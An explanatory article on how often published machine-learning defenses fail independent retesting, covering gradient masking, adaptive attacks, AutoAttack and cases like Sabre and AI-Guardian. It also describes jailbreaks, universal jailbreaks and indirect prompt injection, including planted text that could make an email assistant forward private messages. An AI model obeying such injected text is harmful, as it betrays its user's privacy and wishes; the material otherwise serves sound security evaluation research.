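# How often AI defenses fail independent testing, and what this implies for trust in developers' safety claims

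## What a defense claims and what counts as failure

In machine-learning security, a defense is a method for keeping a model's behavior correct when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. Researchers have been building defenses for image classifiers since about 2014, and more recently for the large language models behind chatbots and AI agents. A defense's designers usually test it themselves and publish the result. When other people then attack it, it often does much worse than the published result. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to the field's terms from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a history of defenses that did well in weak tests and then failed against stronger attacks.

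When a developer reports that a system withstood its tests, how much a reader should believe depends in large part on exactly what the developer claimed and how far a result has to drop on retesting before it counts as a failure.

### The attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the best-known demonstration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. For each pixel value in a photograph of a panda, they worked out whether raising or lowering it would increase the classifier's error, then changed it in that direction by an amount too small to see. The classifier labelled the altered photograph a gibbon with high confidence (OpenAI, *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples*, 2017). Such small changes are enough because there are so many of them.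 In a linear model with n weights of average size m, changing every input value by ε can shift the output by ε × m × n, which is large when n is large. Goodfellow et al. argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

Language models face a different kind of attack, called a jailbreak, which is an input that gets a model to give help that its developers trained it, or set it up, to refuse. Suppose a bank instructs its chatbot to discuss only personal finance. If the chatbot declines a customer's request for a soup recipe, and the customer rewords the request until it provides one, the customer has jailbroken it. That example is harmless, but developers worry about jailbreaks that extract dangerous knowledge, and most of all about universal jailbreaks, which are single reusable inputs that work on most harmful requests in a domain.

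The user of a jailbroken model is the attacker. In a prompt injection the user is more often the victim, because someone else plants text in material that the model processes, such as a web page or an email, and the text makes the model act against its user's wishes. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, ran a harmless version while testing a defense called StruQ. They added text to the data that came with an ordinary task, and scored a success whenever the model printed a fixed phrase in place of the right answer. With a real email assistant, the planted text might have it forward private messages to a stranger. (Vassilev and colleagues call this *indirect* prompt injection and use the shorter name more broadly.)

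### Threat models

No defense holds against an attacker who can do anything. Someone who can rewrite the model's weights, or replace a photograph of a panda with one of a gibbon, will get the label they want. A serious claim therefore includes a threat model, which states what an attacker may know, what they may change and what resources they may use. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that without a threat model, a claim is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute.

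For images, designers usually limit how much an attacker may change each pixel. A common limit is 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 8 steps out of 256. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gives an example of a complete claim: 90% accuracy against an attacker who has full access to the model and changes no pixel value by more than 0.031. Another researcher can check every part of that claim. Text has no comparable measure of change, so threat models for language models depend more on what the attacker knows and which text the attacker controls.

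Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can calculate how any change to the input will affect the output. A black-box attacker can only send queries. Nasr and colleagues further divide black-box attackers into those who see the model's numerical scores for each possible output and those who see only the finished answer. Members of the public who attack a commercial chatbot generally see only the answer.

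Carlini and colleagues justify testing defenses against attackers who know everything about them by citing Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule from cryptography. Under this rule, designers assume that the attacker knows how the system works, and they keep secret only something small and replaceable, like a key. A defense that holds against white-box attackers also holds against black-box ones, but one tested only against black-box attackers may still fail when the attacker knows how it works.

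Limits on the attacker's resources are more disputed. Athalye and colleagues see no point in artificially capping computing power, because a defense that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. Nasr and colleagues would not credit a defense that a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break in 24 hours. But a company protecting a product may reasonably care how hard an attack is. Vassilev and colleagues, arguing for testing before release, point out that extra difficulty can put an attack beyond the effort or skill of the people likely to try it.

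Whoever retests a defense has to respect its threat model too. If the designers claimed robustness to one kind of small change and an attacker succeeds with a different kind of change, the attacker has learned something useful about the defense's limits. But Carlini and colleagues would not call it a break, because the designers never claimed the defense would resist that kind of change.

### Two scores

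Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Strictly, an input should count as robust only if the model correctly labels *every* altered version that the threat model allows. Testers can't check every version, so they run an attack and count the inputs that the model still gets right. A weak attack may miss versions that the model would misclassify, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

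Measured robustness also depends on how testers combine attacks. Suppose a classifier labels every image correctly, and two attacks each make it mislabel a different 30% of the images. If testers report the attacks separately, robust accuracy is 70% against each. A real attacker would use whichever attack works on each image, which lowers robust accuracy to 40%.

For language models, the usual score is attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of targeted tasks, on which the attacker succeeds. A lower rate means a better defense. This score is harder to interpret than robust accuracy. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that it depends on who or what judges a response harmful, which harmful requests the testers chose, and how they combine several tries into one score. The last of these can matter more than everything else.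 If each try has an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 50 tries at the same task succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Both 5% and 92% are valid attack success rates for the same system. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing rates calculated in different ways to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

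### Static tests and adaptive attacks

A static test uses a fixed set of known attacks, chosen without regard to the defense. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the particular defense. Much of the trouble with published results comes from the difference between the two, and a thought experiment from OpenAI shows how.

An image classifier might report probabilities, such as 99.9% airplane and 0.1% cat. An attacker who wants the label "cat" can make small changes to the picture and keep the ones that raise the 0.1%. If the designers alter the classifier to output only the word "airplane", small changes no longer move the output, and the standard attack stalls. The altered classifier still mislabels every picture that the old one mislabelled as a cat, but it appears much more robust on a static test. Researchers call this kind of defense gradient masking, because it hides the gradient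 (how the probabilities change as the picture changes) without correcting the errors. An attacker who knows about the alteration can train a substitute model that does report probabilities, build adversarial examples on it, and try them on the altered classifier, where they very often work.

A static test of a language model defense typically uses a published collection of jailbreaks or injections that worked on earlier models. Nasr and colleagues found that this practice is common. A defense can score very well on such a collection and still do badly against a person who studies the defense for an afternoon. Carlini and colleagues consider tests without adaptive attacks to be of very limited use.

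Calling an evaluation "adaptive" doesn't guarantee that the defense was tested well either. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, studied defenses whose designers had almost all tried adaptive attacks of their own. These attempts fell short, often because the designers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defense without reworking it for theirs. Readers can therefore learn more from which attacks the testers used and how hard they tried than from the label.

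### Why passing proves less than failing

One working attack is enough to show that a defense can be bypassed, whereas the defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Athalye and colleagues describe this asymmetry for adversarial examples. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, describes the same asymmetry for computer security in general, where no observation can establish that an arbitrary system is secure. Running more ordinary tests does not help much. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one in a billion random inputs. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, while an adversary searches for it deliberately.

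The exception is mathematical proof. For some classifiers, researchers can prove that no change below a certain size will alter the label on a given set of images, and a correct proof holds even against attacks that haven't been invented yet. But such a proof doesn't cover other images, and in 2019 the estimated robustness of the best unproven defenses was still far higher than anyone could prove.

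Whether a successful attack refutes a defense depends on the claim. A claim of 60% robust accuracy already allows for the model to misclassify 40% of test images under attack, so one misclassified image doesn't refute it. An attack would have to bring accuracy below 60%. But a single universal jailbreak refutes the claim that a chatbot has none. Failed attacks are also evidence, and they should raise a reader's confidence more if the same attacks would have been likely to succeed against a weak defense. Likelihood ratios can express this precisely.

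### How far a score has to fall

A defense's shortfall is its reported robust accuracy minus the robust accuracy found on retesting, in percentage points. Failure can mean any shortfall, a material shortfall of more than 10 points, or a drop to about the level of an undefended model. Where testers report attack success rates, the same thresholds apply to the rise in that rate.

In an invented example, designers report that their defense gives an image classifier 60% robust accuracy. Without the defense, the same classifier scores about 0% under attack. Here are three possible retests.

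| Retested robust accuracy | Shortfall | Any shortfall | Material shortfall | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 4 points | Yes | No | No |
| 45% | 15 points | Yes | Yes | No |
| 0% | 60 points | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If these were results for three separate defenses, one reviewer could truthfully report that 100% of them failed, another 67% and another 33%. The reviewers would disagree only about what "failed" means. At 45%, a defense falls significantly short of its designers' claim but still provides three quarters of the protection they promised, so somebody might sensibly use it, while at 0% it provides no protection.

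Under the strictest threshold, chance variation can also count as failure. Athalye and colleagues scored some defenses on 1,000 randomly chosen images. At that sample size, two measurements of the same 60% defense on separate samples would differ by 4 points or more about one time in fifteen, even if the original claim was correct. With 10,000 images in each sample, chance would almost never produce such a gap. The 10-point threshold is a choice, but it is well above this variation. It does miss some failures when the original claim was modest, since a defense that drops from 8% to 0% has collapsed without a material shortfall.

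Whether a defense has collapsed depends on which model it is compared with. Thermometer encoding, for example, is a defense that rewrites each pixel value as a string of ones and zeros. Its designers reported 50% robust accuracy for the encoding alone, and Athalye and colleagues cut that to 0%, which is a collapse. The designers also combined it with adversarial training, which trains the classifier on adversarial examples, and reported 80%, but the combination reached 30% in the retest. Compared with an undefended model, that is a material shortfall but not a collapse. But adversarial training without the encoding reaches about 50% under the same limits, so adding the encoding had made the classifier worse.

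### Starting from the record

Suppose, with invented numbers again, that outsiders have retested 40 published defenses and found a material shortfall in 30. Before looking at the details of a newly announced forty-first defense, a reader could reasonably start from a 75% chance that it too has a material shortfall. That 75% is a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in a reference class, which is the set of past cases the reader treats as similar enough to the new one. The reader can then raise or lower the estimate based on the details of the new defense. One of the most important details is whether the evidence is a self-report, which the system's builders produced and published, or an outside test, which people who did not build the system designed and ran.

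Choosing the reference class is the hard part. A record of image-classifier defenses in academic papers may be weak evidence about the safeguards of a commercial chatbot, meaning its refusal training, filters and monitoring taken together. Cases also don't enter the record at random, because researchers choose what to attack. Tramèr and colleagues picked defenses that leading conferences had accepted and that each illustrated a distinct idea. They published results for every defense they picked, so they could not have left out any that held, but their selection is still not a random sample of the defenses that people propose.

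## Image-classifier defenses re-attacked by hand, 2017 to 2024

Image classifiers have the longest record of retesting. The core of that record is four studies from 2017 to 2022, in which researchers took a batch of recent defenses and designed a separate attack for each one. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote the first three, so the studies are not fully independent. The teams also chose their batches by different rules, some of which left more room for picking easy targets.

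Most of the experiments used standard image collections such as MNIST, which contains small gray pictures of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains small color photographs of ten kinds of object. A few defenses came with claims about ImageNet, a larger and much harder collection.

### Detectors that caught only weak attacks

By 2017 several groups had given up on labelling adversarial examples correctly and were building detectors to reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined the ten methods described in the first seven papers to propose such detectors. Choosing papers by date kept them from picking only the methods that looked weak. They considered three attackers: one who doesn't know there is a detector, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows what kind of detector it is but not its trained parameters.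 They measured how much an attacker had to alter an image on average, with no fixed limit on the changes, and looked at whether the alteration was visible.

Six of the ten methods did much worse than their designers believed, even against the attacker who did not know about them, largely because the designers had tested with weak attacks. One detector, which reads the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of the adversarial examples from two simple attacks. Against a stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and also rejected 28% of ordinary images.

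Another detector relied on a statistical difference between natural and adversarial digits. The difference came from the border pixels of MNIST images, which are almost always exactly zero until an attack changes them, and it disappeared on CIFAR-10. A third method scored how typical an image was of its category, on the theory that adversarial examples would look unusual. On CIFAR-10, however, the adversarial version scored as more typical than the original 80% of the time.

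An attacker who knew everything about the defense got past all ten methods. Five gave no added protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images such as digits, so "bypassed" covers a range of outcomes. The strongest method runs the classifier many times with randomly chosen neurons switched off, and rejects images on which the answers vary. It still caught 60% of the altered images in Carlini and Wagner's first tailored attack, but their second attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, that second attack had to change the images about five times as much as an attack on an undefended classifier would, though still too little for a person to notice. Carlini and Wagner called this the only one of the ten methods that they had not completely broken. It stopped few attacks in the end, but it added more to the attacker's work than any other method available.

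### Following a slope that isn't there

Athalye and colleagues had even less choice over which defenses to test. They took every defense at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, whose designers claimed robustness against a white-box attacker without a mathematical proof. Nine qualified, although the designers of one, a method for spotting adversarial examples, did not regard it as a defense. The team kept to the threat model stated by each defense's designers. Seven of the nine relied on gradient masking, and the team circumvented six of those completely and one partially.

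One defense, which randomly rescales and pads each image before classifying it, fell from 32.8% accuracy to 0%. PixelDefend, which first cleans up images with a generative model, fell from 46% to 9%. The attack on Defense-GAN, which uses a similar idea, only partly succeeded, and the defense still classified 55% of digits correctly. The claims for the other two of the nine defenses, both forms of adversarial training, held up. One of these defenses had claimed only 16% accuracy, because its designers had already tested it with a strong attack.

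A one-pixel image can illustrate the arithmetic behind gradient masking. Suppose the pixel's value is 0.50 and the attacker may change it by up to 0.08. The classifier chooses between two labels. Its confidence in the right one is 1.6 − 2*x*, where *x* is the pixel value, and it gives the wrong label whenever that confidence drops below 50%. At 0.50 the confidence is 60%. The attacker calculates the slope there, −2, and learns that raising the pixel value lowers the confidence. In a few small steps, the attacker raises the value to 0.56, where the confidence is 48% and the label is wrong.

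Now the designers add a defense that rounds the pixel value to the nearest tenth before the classifier sees it.

| Pixel value | Confidence in right label, undefended | Confidence in right label, with rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.52 | 56% | 60% |
| 0.54 | 52% | 60% |
| 0.56 | 48% (wrong label) | 40% (wrong label) |
| 0.58 | 44% (wrong label) | 40% (wrong label) |

Rounding makes the confidence change in steps. It is flat around an input of 0.50, so the slope is zero and an attack that follows the slope has no direction to move in. The attack stays where it started, and the tester records the image as robust. But the classifier still gets an input of 0.56 wrong, so the nearest error is about as close as it was without rounding.

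Athalye and colleagues got around such staircases by running each altered image through the real defended classifier but calculating the slope as if there were no rounding. In the example, that slope is again −2, and the attacker reaches 0.56 as before. For defenses that behave randomly, they averaged the slope over many runs.

Most designers seem to have made their models' outputs change in sudden jumps by accident, but the designers of a defense called k-winners-take-all did it on purpose. Their network keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes to the input can make the output jump. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the output and found flat stretches and sudden jumps within changes of 0.1% of the input. Their attack averaged the slope over 20,000 random nearby points, which smoothed out the jumps. The designers had reported 13.1% robust accuracy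 for the plain version and 50.0% for one combined with adversarial training. The attack cut these to 0% and 0.16%.

A reader can often spot gradient masking from implausible results, without running any attack. An attacker who can change an image without limit should always succeed, so if some images survive, the search has stalled. Raising the limit on changes should raise the attacker's success rate, and a many-step attack should beat a single-step one. Random guessing should not find errors that a gradient-based attack has missed. In the example above, about one random guess in five would land on an error.

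The last of the five warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list is a black-box attack that beats a white-box one, even though the white-box attacker knows strictly more. The designers of thermometer encoding had published results with this pattern. Their defense, combined with adversarial training, was 80% accurate against their white-box attack but only 67% accurate against adversarial examples built on a different model. Athalye and colleagues caution that the five signs may not catch every case.

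The 2018 team made a mistake in testing stochastic activation pruning, a defense that switches off neurons at random, which it had reported as broken. *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020), by Dhillon, who helped design the defense, and Carlini, who helped attack it, explains the error. Carlini's rebuilt copy left out a step in which the network averages its answers over many runs, and to restore normal accuracy he had to set one parameter to twice the prescribed value. Against a correct copy, the 2018 attack failed, and accuracy stayed at the level the designers had claimed.

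Dhillon and Carlini then looked for gradient masking. Adversarial examples built on the undefended network made the defended one give the attacker's chosen label 70% of the time, compared with less than 50% for the direct attack, which again suggested masking. An attack that used the undefended network's gradients cut the defended network's accuracy to 0.1%. The 2018 verdict was therefore right, but for about two years it had rested on a faulty test. Dhillon and Carlini found the fault only because both sides had released their code. That should worry anyone relying on the 2017 study, because seven of the ten detectors it tested were rebuilt from descriptions.

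### Defenses that had already faced tailored attacks

Inexperience could explain these early failures, since few designers at the time had tried to break their own work. By 2020, such testing was more common. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defenses from three leading conferences, and according to Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, the designers of all but three had tried an adaptive attack. All thirteen defenses were claimed to withstand white-box attacks. Twelve protected image classifiers and one protected a speech recognizer.

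The team circumvented all thirteen defenses, and its members say they held back no results. Before publication, they contacted all the designers and offered to share their adversarial examples. Twelve of the thirteen groups replied, and all confirmed that the attacks worked, so it is hard to blame the result on badly rebuilt copies of the defenses.

Wherever the figures allow a comparison, accuracy fell short by more than 10 points. The team did not aim to reduce accuracy to zero, and it didn't always fall that far. One defense blends each image with others before classifying it. Its accuracy fell from about 57% to 43.9%. The same network without blending scored 42.5%, so blending added only 1.4 points. Fooling the defended speech recognizer took slightly larger changes to the sound than fooling an undefended one, with a median of 46 units compared with 41.

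How far a score falls depends heavily on the attacker's persistence. The designers of one defense trained several networks to disagree with one another, and reported 48.4% accuracy for the group against small changes. Tramèr and colleagues started from the designers' own attack and adjusted it in stages:

| Change to the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Triple the size of each step | 26% |
| Take 50 steps instead of 10 | 20% |
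| Take 250 steps | 10% |
| Attack each image three times | 7% |
| Add a different kind of attack | 5% |
| Repeat that attack a few times | 0% |

All of these are correct measurements of the same defense under the same limit. Nothing in the table required a new idea, only more computing time and a suspicion that the first number was too good. (The designers' figure was slightly higher than that of a leading adversarially trained model at a larger limit, which Tramèr and colleagues thought unlikely to be real.)

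In another case the designers seemed to have done everything right, and the team at first expected the defense to hold. It trains a separate detector for each category. The classifier picks a label, and the detector for that label can then reject the image. The designers wrote a sensible adaptive attack, but after fooling the classifier it tried to fool the detectors for all the wrong labels, when only the detector for the chosen label mattered. The attack could make only a small change to the image, and it used much of that change on detectors that didn't matter. An attack aimed at one label at a time cut accuracy from the designers' figure of 30% to 11%. For a second version of the defense, accuracy fell from the designers' 55% to 37%, which is lower than adversarial training alone achieves.

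### Robustness that belonged to the model underneath

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, tested nine recent defenses from a newer family. These defenses do extra work on each image as it arrives, either cleaning it or adjusting the network to suit it. The team chose the nine for variety, a looser rule than taking every defense at a conference. Six had appeared at main conferences, one at a workshop and two only as preprints. The attacker had full access and could change each CIFAR-10 pixel by up to 8 steps out of 255, or 2 steps for closed-loop control.

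Most of these defenses are added to an existing classifier, so the team also measured that classifier without the defense. The table lists the nine defenses by the size of their shortfall.

| Defense | Reported accuracy | Retested accuracy | Classifier alone | Shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step purification | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 52.5 |
| Self-supervised purification | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 47.3 |
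| Score-based purification | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 36.0 |
| Closed-loop control | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 28.9 |
| Anti-adversary | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 12.6 |
| AID-Purifier | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 8.9 |
| Differential-equation layer | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 5.6 |
| Contrastive reversal | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 5.4 |
| Counter-attack on the input | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 4.7 |

All nine scored lower than reported, but only five had a material shortfall. (For closed-loop control, the 34.5% is what Croce and colleagues got when they repeated the designers' test. The designers themselves had reported 50%.)

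The last two columns show that the four defenses with the smallest shortfalls all did worse than the classifier on its own. Their designers had started from models that already resisted attack, and those models supplied the robustness. For three of the four, "no better" is a safer description than "worse", because several of the tests used 1,000 images, where a gap of one or two points may be chance. The defenses with the largest shortfalls did add some robustness. Score-based purification took a classifier from no robustness to 33.7%, about half of what its designers had claimed.

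A shortfall therefore measures how wrong a claim was, but is little help in judging whether the defense is worth having. A buyer would also want to consider the slowdown, since classifying an image took between 2 and 518 times as long with these defenses as without them.

### Impossible numbers at a security conference

In 2023 and again in 2024, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P), one of the top computer security conferences, accepted a defense whose published results could not have been correct.

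The 2023 defense, AI-Guardian, overlays a secret pattern on each image and shuffles the labels in a secret order, to keep attackers who don't know the secret from crafting effective attacks. Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, recovered the secret by sending the system images and studying its scores, using code that OpenAI's language model GPT-4 wrote under his direction. Robust accuracy fell from a claimed 98% to 8%, and the designers acknowledged the break. The case shows that reviewers at a leading conference can miss a bad evaluation, but it is not evidence of how often defenses fail, because Carlini picked this one partly because he thought it "obviously insecure".

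Carlini (2024) had good grounds for suspicion. In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, he points to a graph in which attackers succeeded only about 30% of the time even when they could change every pixel by 2.5. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a change of 1 is enough to turn any picture into any other.

The 2024 defense, Sabre, filters images before classifying them. Its designers reported more than 60% accuracy on MNIST digits when the attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.5, but the true maximum is 10%. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so every pixel is within 0.5 of middle gray, and the attacker can turn every digit into the same gray square. No filter or training method can recover the digit from that square, so the classifier can only guess among ten digits and will be right about one time in ten.

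Sabre's designers also reported that one of their classifiers, for spoken commands, was more accurate when under attack than when not. They explained in a reply, printed in full in Carlini (2024), *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, that Sabre filters more strongly when it encounters more noise, which also helps with ordinary noise. Carlini answered that leaving the input alone would then be a stronger attack than any they had used. The designers accepted that the reasoning about the gray square was theoretically sound but said that an attack might not find such changes. That may well be true, but it means the 60% reflected the attacks they had tried and not the robustness of the defense.

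The cause turned out to be one line in their test code. It replaced the filter's real slope with a poor estimate, and when Carlini removed it, accuracy fell to 0%. The designers then issued three revised versions in turn:

- The second version rounded pixel values using a function whose slope pointed the wrong way almost everywhere, so a slope-following attack walked *away* from the errors. Carlini corrected for this and reached a 100% attack success rate on CIFAR-10, using a model he had trained himself. On MNIST the rate was only 21%, but other researchers had reported 13% in 2017 for rounding with no Sabre at all.
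- The third version rounded values elsewhere in the network and appeared to reach 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10. When the attack ignored the rounding, accuracy was 0%.
- The fourth version dropped the rounding. The standard attack now raised accuracy to 100%, so Carlini reversed the attack's direction, which brought accuracy down to 4%. By his account, the designers did not agree to check the resulting images.

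The designers also said that they had taken "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the best of several existing attacks for each image, and that they had left for future work any attacks built specifically against Sabre. Their statement that Sabre withstood adaptive attacks was accurate under that definition, but most readers in the field would have taken it as a much stronger claim.

### Why weak tests keep getting published

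The first of three causes Carlini gives in his 2020 essay is that testing a defense properly is hard, especially for machine-learning researchers with no background in security. The second is a shortage of reviewers who can tell a good test from a bad one. Each big machine-learning conference was receiving 50 to 100 papers on defenses at the time, so a few were bound to reach only reviewers without the right experience.

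The third cause is the designers' incentives. Someone who has spent six months building a defense has little to gain by breaking it, because conferences rarely accept negative results. Carlini doesn't suggest that anyone plans a bad evaluation, but strong attacks take time to develop and nobody requires them. Reviewers make the problem worse by favoring high scores against every kind of attacker over modest claims about a restricted threat model.

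This is one experienced attacker's diagnosis, and nobody in these studies measured how much each cause contributes, but the cases fit it. The one-detector-per-category defense was an honest effort that contained a subtle mistake, which suggests difficulty. The S&P reviewers missed results that contradicted simple arithmetic, which suggests a lack of expertise. Better guidance could fix mistakes that come from inexperience, but if designers have little reason to look hard for flaws, somebody else has to look for them.

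Testing practice arguably improved in the early years. Tramèr and colleagues put the share of defenses tested with adaptive attacks at close to zero in 2017 and one third in 2018. Of the thirteen defenses in their 2020 study, ten had been tested this way. Code also became easier to obtain. Only three of the ten detectors in the 2017 study came with code, while the designers of all thirteen defenses in the 2020 study published theirs or supplied it on request. This made errors by both defenders and attackers easier to find.

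All thirteen defenses still failed despite better practice. The attackers needed only existing techniques in 2020, whereas they had to invent some in 2018. Carlini left the question in his title unanswered. He was most troubled that the designers knew about gradient masking and argued at length that their defenses did not depend on it.

Four years later, the Sabre paper included no attack tailored to its defense. By then Carlini had broken more than 30 published defenses. He thought hundreds of people had the skills to do the same, and he was surprised that so few were trying. He offered to buy dinner for anyone who broke the next defense at a top security conference before he did.

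## One standard test applied to many defenses

By 2021 researchers had written more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, according to *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021). The few people who attacked other people's defenses by hand could not have kept up. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) had already introduced a faster test, AutoAttack, which runs the same four attacks with the same settings on every classifier. The test is static because nobody adjusts it to the defense, but it is still strong because it computes new adversarial examples for each model instead of replaying old ones.

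### Four attacks with fixed settings

Most designers test with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that follows the slope in small steps and pulls the image back whenever a change exceeds the limit. Croce and Hein found two common reasons why PGD makes a model look more robust than it is. A badly chosen step size can stall the search, and so can the formula that scores how wrong the classifier is.

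The usual formula, cross-entropy, depends on the probability that the classifier gives to the right label. If a classifier's raw scores for three labels are 5, 4 and 1, the top label gets a probability of 72%, and a small change to the image will move that figure. Multiplying every raw score by 1,000 keeps the labels in the same order for every image, so the classifier makes exactly the same mistakes. But the top probability is now so close to 100% that a computer rounds the formula's slope to zero, which is another case of gradient masking.

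Croce and Hein's alternative formula divides the gap between the first and second scores by the gap between the first and third. In the example, this ratio is 1/4 before the multiplication and 1,000/4,000 after it, which is the same value, so the attack still has a slope it can use.

AutoAttack includes one version of PGD for each formula, and both shrink their steps automatically when progress slows. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes to square patches of the image, up to 5,000 times, without using slopes. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. The table gives the accuracy of five CIFAR-10 models under each attack.

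| Defense | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, new formula | FAB | Square | All four | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Neural level sets | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% | 43.2% |
| Replacement training loss | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 31.4% |
| Jacobian regularization | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% | 15.5% |
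| k-winners-take-all | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |

A tester using only the first attack would have measured 89.5% robust accuracy for the replacement loss, when the true figure was zero. Against k-winners-take-all, FAB did not change the label of a single correctly classified image. PGD with the new formula was the only attack that never failed badly on the models without a random component. At worst, it was about 12 points behind the best of the four attacks.

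### Most claims were a little high, and some were far off

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components, most of them from recent conference papers. For 48 of the 49, accuracy was lower than the designers had reported. The shortfall was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. The largest was for an MNIST classifier, whose accuracy fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. AutoAttack uses about as much computing power as the designers' own tests did on average, so extra computing power does not explain these results.

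The exception scored 0.03 points higher than its designers had reported. They had tested it with a 200-step attack restarted 180 times, a much longer search than AutoAttack's.

The 25 CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested at the usual limit of 8 steps out of 255 per pixel are the best group for examining the spread, because the test images and the limit were the same for all of them.

| Shortfall | Number of models |
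|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Up to 3 points | 9 |
| More than 3, up to 6 | 6 |
| More than 6, up to 10 | 0 |
| More than 10, up to 20 | 2 |
| More than 20, up to 30 | 3 |
| More than 30 | 4 |

The median shortfall is 4.0 points and the mean is 11.5. The mean is higher because nine of the 25 models lost an average of 26.5 points, accounting for 83% of all the points lost. The other sixteen lost an average of about 3 points. Only one model was close to the mean, at 11.52 points, and the nearest models on either side lost 5.74 and 15.24.

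The small and large shortfalls seem to have different causes. The small ones come from tests that were roughly right but slightly too weak. Chance may also explain a point or two, because some designers measured accuracy on only part of the test set. But chance alone would have raised the measured accuracy of some models and lowered that of others, and it fell for 24 of the 25. Where the shortfall was large, the designers' test had missed most of the model's weaknesses.

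Of the nine models with material shortfalls, three fell to 0.3% accuracy or less under attack. The other six kept between 27% and 43%, far better than an undefended classifier. Their reported figures were all higher than that of ordinary adversarial training, but on retesting all six did worse.

The highest reported accuracies were the least reliable. Of the five models with the highest figures, four fell by more than 20 points. The defense with the best published figure, 68.7%, ranked seventeenth of the 25 under the standard test. This is roughly to be expected, because faulty tests produce high scores, so ranking defenses by published score puts those with faulty tests near the top. Peer review did not filter them out either, since leading conferences had accepted the papers behind seven of the nine models.

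Classifiers with a random component did worse. Croce and Hein averaged the gradient over 20 runs, left out FAB, and measured lower accuracy under attack than the designers had reported in all nine cases, by more than 10 points in seven. This is limited evidence about randomized defenses in general, because the nine cases cover only six models from three papers, and Croce and Hein had to extrapolate the designers' figures from published tables in six of the cases.

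The standard test found a material shortfall in 13 of 49 models, a much better record than the hand-made attacks would suggest. In the same year, Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defenses they attacked. Part of the difference is probably that tailored attacks find more flaws, and part is that many of the 49 models were variations on adversarial training. The count also omits defenses whose designers did not reply to Croce and Hein or had no model or code to share.

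### Training against the attack

Adversarial training held up better than any other approach that came without a proof. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it its standard form by writing the contest between designer and attacker as a single problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, δ is a change that the threat model allows, θ is the network's weights and L is the error. The attacker solves the inner part by finding the change that maximizes the error, and the designer solves the outer part by choosing weights that keep this worst-case error low, averaged over all images (the E). In practice, the training program runs PGD on a batch of images against the current network, adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered images, and repeats.

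If the designer could solve the inner part exactly, a low enough worst-case error would guarantee that no allowed change fools the network. PGD finds only an approximate answer, so it gives no such guarantee. To see how good the approximation was, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at many different altered images, but nearly all the errors were about the same size. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack that relies on slopes would do much better than PGD.

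Mądry and colleagues invited others to test that conjecture. In *cifar10 challenge* (2017), they released a trained network and kept a public table of the best attacks on it. Their own attack reduced its accuracy to 47.04% in December 2017, and by August 2018 the best outside attack had reduced it to 44.71%. AutoAttack reduced it to 44.04% in 2020, 3 points below the developers' own result. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers, still listed 44.04% in April 2026. This network is one of the two that researchers most often use to test new attacks, so few defenses have faced more of them.

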